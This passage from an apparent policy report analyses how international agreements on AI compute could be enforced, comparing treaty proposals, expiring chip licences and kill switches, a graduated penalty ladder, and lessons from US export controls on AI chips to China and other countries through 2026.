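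The main weakness of this approach is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls to about a third each year. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable systems every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal.

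### Three proposals

Belfield imagines an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safeguards for training the most powerful systems and monitor compliance. Under an accompanying "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant. They could reassess a state that later came into compliance.

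This goes further than the NPT, which lets exporters supply a non-nuclear-weapon state as long as safeguards cover the material. Under Belfield's agreement, a new customer needs a favourable finding before it can receive chips, so it would get none if the agency deadlocked. In nuclear institutions, deadlock has usually protected the suspected state. But a state that already had a favourable finding would presumably keep it until someone withdrew it. Belfield does not specify who would withdraw it, by what vote or how fast, and he sets no steps between full supply and none.

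Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that dozens of models had already passed by mid-2025, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored data centre. A technical body under an Executive Council would track the chips. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus.

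The technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse them to everyone else. If a member broke the rules, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The draft does not require any of these responses, and neither its article on chip sales nor its article on disputes would automatically stop deliveries to the violator. In this respect it resembles Article XII of the IAEA Statute, but its process would be quicker. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Council had approved a special inspection.

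Under one firmer provision, operators must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a breach, much as the IAEA may act under its 1972 model agreement when it can't verify that no diversion has occurred. But either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decision.

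*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button". Each chip would have a licence for a limited number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down severely until a regulator or treaty body renewed the licence. They could refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country.

The paper describes escalating penalties for companies. A cloud provider that failed to check its customers could face fines, then a ban on access, and possibly prosecution. For states, the paper mentions revoked licences, self-disabling chips and trade restrictions, without setting an order or matching each penalty to a breach. It also does not specify whether a national or an international authority would issue the licences. If a national authority issued them, a government could license its own secret project.

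| | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No finding that the state complies | Council finds a violation; separately, monitors can't verify what chips are doing | Breach of the licence terms or compute limit |
| Who decides | Not specified | US–China Executive Council, by consensus | National regulator or treaty body |
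| What the violator loses | New advanced chips | Possibly hardware and trade; use of chips that monitors can't verify | Permission to run its chips |
| Steps for states | None | A list of options, though force is a last resort | None |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the last two of these. Four include kill switches in the chips, three include expiring licences, and three include export controls on AI chips. The comparison covers technical measures but not penalties or the institutions that would impose them. The proposals are also more detailed about detecting a breach than punishing one.

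### Fuel runs out, but chips keep working

A supplier can eventually stop a power station's reactor by ending fuel deliveries, because the reactor uses up its fuel, but an AI chip will keep doing the same work after deliveries stop, until it breaks.

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips when its suppliers cut it off, and 5 percent of the remaining chips fail each year. A rival starts with the same number but keeps buying newer, better ones, so its total computing power grows 2.5 times a year. These rates are assumptions. The table shows the rival's computing power as the equivalent number of original chips.

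| Years since the cut-off | Violator's working chips | Rival's equivalent | Violator's power as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 250,000 | 38% |
| 2 | 90,250 | 625,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 85,700 | 1,562,500 | 5% |

After two years the violator has fallen far behind, but it still has about 90,000 working chips. Belfield argues that a state can't usefully stockpile advanced chips because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. That is a good argument if the state wants to keep up with the leading developers.

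The threat of a cut-off is a weak deterrent if the state wants to complete only one forbidden training run. The MIRI draft calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 90,000 H100s would pass the limit in about three hours. A cut-off also wouldn't stop the state from running better algorithms on the chips it already has. If the operations needed for a given result keep falling threefold a year, the violator's 90,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken about 800,000 at the start. Scher and colleagues would ban much AI research partly for this reason.

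A strict agreement would weaken the threat further, because it would also slow the violator's rivals. The MIRI draft would let the Council limit yearly world production of AI chips to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. If the rival's computing power grew by only 10 percent a year, the violator would still have three-quarters as much after two years. The limit would make it harder for a state to stockpile chips before a breach, but the state would also lose less by missing later deliveries.

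### Making chips behave more like fuel

Expiring licences and remote disablement would let a supplier apply a cut-off to chips it has already delivered. A chip with an expiring licence needs a new coded approval from time to time, and slows down or stops without one. Remote disablement instead leaves the chip running until somebody sends it an order to stop.

Under a licence, supply ends if nobody acts, as American aid to Pakistan did under the Pressler amendment. A government with a veto could block an order to disable chips, but might be unable to force other governments to renew a licence. A violator could also avoid a remote order by disconnecting its chips from the network, but this would not renew their licences. Licences can work on chips with no internet connection, since an operator can load the approval from a storage device.

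Short licences could make a cut-off a much stronger deterrent. Suppose a government would lose 6 units for each year without any working chips, and would need four years to build its own supply. If its suppliers only stop deliveries and its losses are proportional to the chips that fail, it loses about 2.3 units over those four years. With three-month licences, which work like a three-month stock of fuel, it loses 22.5. If inspectors catch 60 percent of breaches and every breach they catch is punished, the average loss is 13.5 with the licences and about 1.4 without them, so only the licences would deter a breach worth 10.

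A government that complied would know that foreign officials could still stop its computers within three months, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of losing supply despite complying was enough to make a threat fail. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need approval from several governments, and the risk to compliant states would depend on how many had to agree.

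Suppose three governments each hold a key. Each government decides independently, refusing a violator 80 percent of the time and wrongly refusing an honest state 5 percent of the time.

| Approvals needed to keep chips running | Chance that a violator is cut off | Chance that an honest state is cut off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99% | 14% | 85 points |
| Any two | 90% | Less than 1% | 89 points |
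| Any one | 51% | Almost none | 51 points |

Requiring two approvals works best in this example, because no single government can cut off an honest state or protect a violator. But allies tend to decide together, so the advantage would be smaller if close partners held two of the three keys.

### How ready is the technology?

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that researchers could have a basic licensing system ready within a year. It would use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and would work on chips already in use. A well-resourced government could probably tamper with it or forge licences. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip's owner could simply decline to install the update. Versions built into tamper-resistant hardware would take several years of research.

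*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including enforcement built into chips, are also the least mature. A licence for a fixed number of operations needs a reliable counter on the chip, and the survey classes such counters as still requiring research and development. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. H100s already count their operations, but their counters were designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

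Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They expect development to take two to five years and think engineers could then refit existing chips in another one or two, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. On either estimate, an agreement signed soon would have to begin without dependable licences. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries during that time, and a country that made its own chips could leave the controls out.

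Until then, the alternative is to put inspectors in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically sufficient for the chips that inspectors know about because, as a last resort, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. That should work against a company that breaks the rules in a cooperative country. If the government is the violator, the operator will probably obey it, and the inspectors can only report that the operator has not cut the power.

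Neither inspections nor new hardware would cover chips that a state had hidden beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research institute Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Most of the other 4.5 million are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a secret project could easily be hidden among them.

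Licensing hardware could be useful even before it is tamper-proof. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. A broken seal would be a good trigger for a cut-off, because it is easier to prove than the purpose of a computation and hard to blame on poor bookkeeping.

### An illustrative ladder

None of the three proposals sets out penalties for states in a fixed order. The ladder of penalties below illustrates how drafters might combine the proposals' tools, and its time limits are guesses. In line with the earlier evidence on graduated penalties, it treats faulty records lightly and holds back deliveries while inspectors investigate.

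| Step | Trigger | Who acts | Consequence | How supply resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Late or faulty declaration | Technical body | A deadline to correct it; deliveries continue | The state corrects its records |
| 2. Extra inspection | Missing chips, or errors that the state doesn't correct | Technical body | Closer inspection; new shipments wait | Inspectors resolve the discrepancy |
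| 3. Suspended deliveries | Inspectors confirm an undeclared data centre, or the state keeps them out for 14 days | Suppliers, automatically, unless most other members vote to continue | No new chips, spare parts or chip-making equipment | The state declares the site and inspectors check it |
| 4. Lapsed licences | A forbidden training run, tampering with chips, or 60 days at step 3 | Licensing governments stop renewing | Chips stop when their current licences run out | The state ends the work and lets inspectors confirm it; short licences resume first |
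| 5. Expulsion | A year of refusal after licences lapse | Vote of the other members | Treatment as a non-member, with no chips, equipment or rented computing | A new application and a full inspection |

The response to a grave breach should start at step 4. If inspectors caught a forbidden training run and the members then spent 30 days on each of the first three steps, the violator in the earlier example could perform nearly 700 times the permitted number of operations before anyone stopped renewing its licences. Even a three-month licence would be too long if the state had just renewed it, so drafters might want monthly licences for the largest data centres.

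No step in the cut-off can take back what the violator has learned or the AI system it has trained, which is a file that anyone can copy. The violator still needs chips to run the system, so lapsed licences would limit how widely it could be used. In this respect an AI system is easier to control than a finished bomb, which works whether or not its owner has reactor fuel. But running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training does, and the violator might have hidden enough chips to do that.

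Step 4 could also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same data centres. Licensing governments would find it easier to act if they could keep those services running. The MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing systems but not train large new ones. The members could offer a violator licences for chips restricted in this way, although it would then have working chips to tamper with.

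Expulsion comes last because it frees a state from inspection as well as cutting off its supply. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this when a state leaves voluntarily by requiring it to give a year's notice and, within that year, hand over its large groups of chips or have them permanently disabled under supervision. This is in effect a right of return and would be just as hard to enforce, although a state whose licences have lapsed has less to gain by keeping the hardware.

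### When the violator makes the chips

The ladder depends on the other members controlling something the violator needs. This is plausible for most countries, but much less so for the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and are the two countries the MIRI draft puts in charge.

No country yet makes the most advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, but depend on factories in Taiwan, Dutch machines and memory made mostly in South Korea. If the United States broke an agreement, its partners could in theory cut off its chip supply. Belfield makes a similar point about a different dispute, arguing that American allies shut out of a joint AI project could slow the United States down by withholding their machines, chips and expertise.

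It is hard to imagine Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cutting off the United States over a breach. All three rely on American military protection, and in the 1970s the United States used that dependence to hold Taiwan to its nuclear promises. They would also lose their largest customers for chips and equipment. The United States already has an enormous stock of chips, so stopping deliveries would take years to have much effect.

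A cut-off by foreign suppliers would hurt China less because it has begun making its own AI chips. American export controls already deny China many advanced chips, and its response to them gives some idea of how it would react to a cut-off.

The MIRI draft would also let the United States or China block a finding against itself, or even an inspection on its territory, because the Council decides by consensus and the draft makes no exception for an accused member. Drafters could exclude the accused member from the vote, but on a Council of two the accuser would then judge the case alone. A larger Council would help if some of its members were not close allies of either side.

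The draft does let any member take protective actions without the Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcement against China or the United States would then depend on whether the other was willing to sabotage or bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Baruch's 1946 plan to abolish the veto had the same difficulty.

Scher and colleagues discuss a less violent option but don't include it in the draft. The United States and China could each install kill switches in the other's large data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Each would have something to lose by cheating, no matter who made the chips. But in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each might fear the other would use its switches first, and so have reason to use its own early or to keep a secret reserve of chips without switches.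 Switches that only suspended the chips for a few weeks would be less dangerous, because both sides could reverse a mistake.

A chip-making country could also produce new chips without switches or licences. To prevent this, inspectors would have to follow every chip from the factory to the data centre, as the MIRI draft requires. The draft would also halt production at any factory they could not monitor. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart its factories, but would need time to make enough chips for a large training run. The other members could use that time to respond, and could extend it by withholding the spare parts and servicing that the factories' foreign machines need.

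Scher and colleagues also mention discouraging withdrawal by placing important data centres in third countries, where other governments could confiscate or destroy them if their owner's country left the agreement. This might also help after a breach, because the violator could not order the local operators to keep the power on, as it could at home. However, neither the United States nor China is likely to put its most sensitive computing abroad, and each would want to know what the other had kept at home.

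## What do chip export controls show about such a threat?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow China's military and AI development. China had not broken any agreement about how it would use the chips, and the United States set no conditions China could meet to regain access. The controls therefore deny supply, much like a refusal to sell enrichment equipment, and provide no evidence about whether an announced penalty deters cheating.

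Chip export controls give some evidence about three things a compute-use agreement would depend on: how steady American supply policy is, how fast a country can replace chips it can no longer buy, and whether governments will buy chips that foreigners might track or switch off.

### Rules that kept changing

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip controls from China to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, got a quota equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips until the end of 2027.

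The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that companies and allied governments had protested. BIS did not repeal the framework until November 2026, so for eighteen months buyers faced a published rule that BIS did not enforce.

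Policy on the H20 changed faster. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for China to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

The H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, came next. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, sellers had to identify remote users, and the chips had to pass through an American laboratory, which let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff.

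Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

| Date | American decision | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | China loses Nvidia's best chips |
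| October 2023 | Tighter limits | China can buy only weaker chips, later including the H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | Most other countries expect quotas |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | China loses the H20 |
| May 2025 | Framework not enforced | The quotas never start |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | China may buy the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Approved Chinese companies may buy a much better chip |
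| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad | Data centres need a licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

### What a buyer would conclude

A foreign government could not doubt that Washington can stop supplies quickly. It would have less reason to think that a cut-off would last, or that its own conduct would determine when supplies stopped and resumed. Buyers of Nvidia's H20 chip had broken no rule when Washington restricted sales in April 2025, and Washington agreed to let sales resume in July without any correction on their part. American officials linked the reversal to a deal over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, whose export China had restricted that spring.

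The two governments made a similar trade that autumn. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. A country that supplies something the United States needs can bargain for a shorter penalty. The H20 ban lasted about three months, and in the earlier example a government would lose only 1.5 units from a stoppage of that length.

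The promise to continue supply looks weak too. If a government in the same example saw an even chance of losing its chips even if it complied, cheating would add an average of only 5.4 to its losses, down from 10.8, which is too little to deter a breach worth 10.

The United States has surprised allies with its export controls too, though a treaty partner might reasonably expect better treatment than China, a rival to which it never promised chips. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the indefinite permission that let two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. It accused neither company of a breach, and said the arrangement put American firms at a disadvantage. The companies later received yearly licences instead, so their factories kept running.

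### Finding substitutes

Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers get their computing power from several sources.

| Source | Latest figures | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Fewer than about 500,000 comparable to the H200 expected in 2026 | Growing |
| Licensed American chips | $2.4 billion in one quarter; about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Stopped |
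| Smuggled chips | One American prosecution over servers worth $2.5 billion | Unclear |
| Chips rented abroad | One company expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027 | Probably shrinking |

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would have let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. Chinese output seems to be rising. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he was not counting quite the same thing.

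Quality is also a problem. Tang and Tran report that the H200 still has better software, uses less power for the same work and connects more easily into large clusters. Even the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The think tank CNAS put the 2024 number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. At around $30,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has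 never allowed China to buy (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore, and for years this seemed to be legal. CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, that capacity could power about 600,000 H100s if ByteDance used all of it for AI.

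American officials can reduce this supply because the rented chips are American. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The president of Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The forecast loss is more than four times what Nvidia would earn from a year of licensed sales to China at the autumn rate. Nvidia replied that other customers were waiting for the chips.

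The substitution time therefore depends on which source one considers. With less rented computing power, China would probably suffer more from a complete cut-off in 2027 than it would have in 2026. Over a longer period, growing Chinese production should shorten the substitution time, but demand is growing too. Suppose Chinese factories can meet a quarter of the country's demand and double their output every year. They would catch up with demand in two years if it stayed constant, but would need almost five if it grew by 50 percent a year.

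China is also accepting a shortage now to become less dependent later. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If the production estimate is right, Beijing was keeping out more high-end chips than its own factories would make all year, while Chinese companies wanted more computing power. Officials have also reportedly approved some imports only if the buyers also bought Chinese chips.

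A government that refuses chips in this way gives up some computing power, but the supplier can no longer threaten to withhold them.

### China's summons to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip and provide documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry location tracking, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

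Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden way for outsiders to control them. A few days later its chief security officer published a statement rejecting kill switches altogether, saying that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and that August Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for their market.

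These events suggest that a government may reject chips merely because it suspects a rival could disable them. The regulator never published evidence that the H20 had a disabling feature. An agreement that openly put expiring licences into chips would give buyers much stronger reason for concern.

But China had other reasons to reject the H20, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext. It wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had annoyed Chinese officials by saying on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Tang and Tran think that tighter monitoring of chips does make governments more worried about spying and more inclined to build their own supply, but they also think Beijing may be using its import limits as a bargaining tool.

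China was also responding to a control that only the other side would hold. China might accept licences under a treaty that put the same locks on American chips, or that required several governments to agree before anyone could switch a chip off. Nobody has made such an offer, so the summons isn't evidence of how China would respond to one.

Buyers elsewhere will soon face a milder version. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can report which country a chip is in. Tang and Tran describe early methods of this kind as accurate only to within a few hundred miles. Nvidia's software can't disable a chip, so customers who accept it may still refuse a chip with an expiring licence.

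### Terms for trusted buyers

The Diffusion Framework also made a conditional offer to companies from middle-tier countries. A company could apply to become a trusted buyer, and approval would raise its limit in stages to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary quota for its whole country. It had to meet strict security standards and show that it was removing Chinese suppliers from its supply chain. BIS strongly encouraged applicants to get an assurance from their own government first, and four American departments had to approve each application.

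Like the IAEA's fuel bank, the scheme set out what buyers had to do to qualify. It would have been a useful test of conditional supply, but it ended before it took effect, and the November 2026 rule abolished trusted status for data centres (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). CSIS had warned that wealthy middle-tier countries with AI ambitions would resent rules meant to keep them a generation behind, and that some countries might develop their own technology together rather than depend on Washington's goodwill.

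The Gulf states provide a better test because the United States did deliver there. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had close ties to Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both Chinese and American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April, under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to negotiate. G42 still needed American chips and had no comparable alternative, so it resembled Taiwan in the 1970s more than it did China. But the investment may have persuaded G42 as much as the fear of losing supply did.

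During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary arrangement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Deliveries stalled for months, partly because American officials wanted the Emirates to finalise its promised investments in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

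A condition about investment may weaken the security conditions, because an honest buyer could lose supply in a dispute over money. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to the Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Those companies now have an approved status that they could lose.

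Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the US government has ever suspended a chip licence because a buyer broke its terms. American law keeps most information about individual licences confidential, so other buyers might never learn of a suspension or be deterred by it. A supplier that wants its threat to work should publish the penalties it imposes, at least in outline.

One cut-off for suspected cheating did become public. In October 2024 investigators took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and the United States blacklisted it in January 2025. By then TSMC had reportedly made more than two million of the chips, which Huawei appears to have kept. That is enough for about a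 million of Huawei's later processors, which use two each.

### A warning to other countries

The November 2026 rule comes closer to a standing commitment than anything else in American chip policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chips, lowering their status in the export control system, and temporarily banning exports to the people and companies involved.

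Governments receive this warning before they have done anything wrong, but "will consider" commits the United States to very little. BIS does not say how much evasion a country would have to tolerate before facing a penalty, who would make that finding, or which penalty would come first. The suppliers' nuclear guidelines have the same weakness, although under them the suppliers at least promise to meet within a month.

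The rule is firmer for data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale. They must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. The trigger is clear, but the length and severity of the restrictions remain open.

BIS has made the warning less fair, and probably less effective, by changing its position on what its rules already prohibited. It used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It now says that renting such power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data centre that followed the earlier advice could therefore be accused of a violation, and following the published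 rules no longer protects buyers if regulators can redefine a breach afterwards.

Malaysia's experience is similar. In July 2025, shortly after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The threat seems to have changed Malaysian policy. Days after his statement, the United States nevertheless required licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American officials may have had good reason to think the Malaysian measures inadequate, but the rule does not specify what a country must do to leave the list.

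The American limit would also be far too loose for a strict compute-use agreement. By the MIRI draft treaty's arithmetic, 750 H100s could reach its cap of 10²⁴ operations in about sixteen days. A company could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, none of which would need a licence.

### Writing the controls into law

Congress may soon make American policy harder to reverse. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the package. In November the White House commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

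| Bill | Main provision | Effect on a future threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips need location tracking or inventory checks | Better detection of smuggling |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; more control by Congress | Less freedom for a president to relent |
| Match Act | Allies must join limits on chip-making equipment for China, or Washington imposes them | A longer substitution time |

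The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a tracking method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that one permitted method is "periodic" inspection, which could give a company time to move incriminating items off site before inspectors arrived. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

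The AI Overwatch Act would leave the president less discretion than section 129 does, because the ban on Blackwell chips would apply without a presidential finding. But China could not end the ban by complying with any condition, so the act would make US denial of chips more reliable without giving China a reason to accept limits on how it uses compute.

Washington and Beijing have discussed chips directly, mainly as goods to trade. Reuters describes the H200 arrangement as a licensing agreement the two governments negotiated. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two leaders met in September 2026, amid a debate about chip controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

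A compute-use agreement would need both governments to stop trading chip licences for concessions on other matters.
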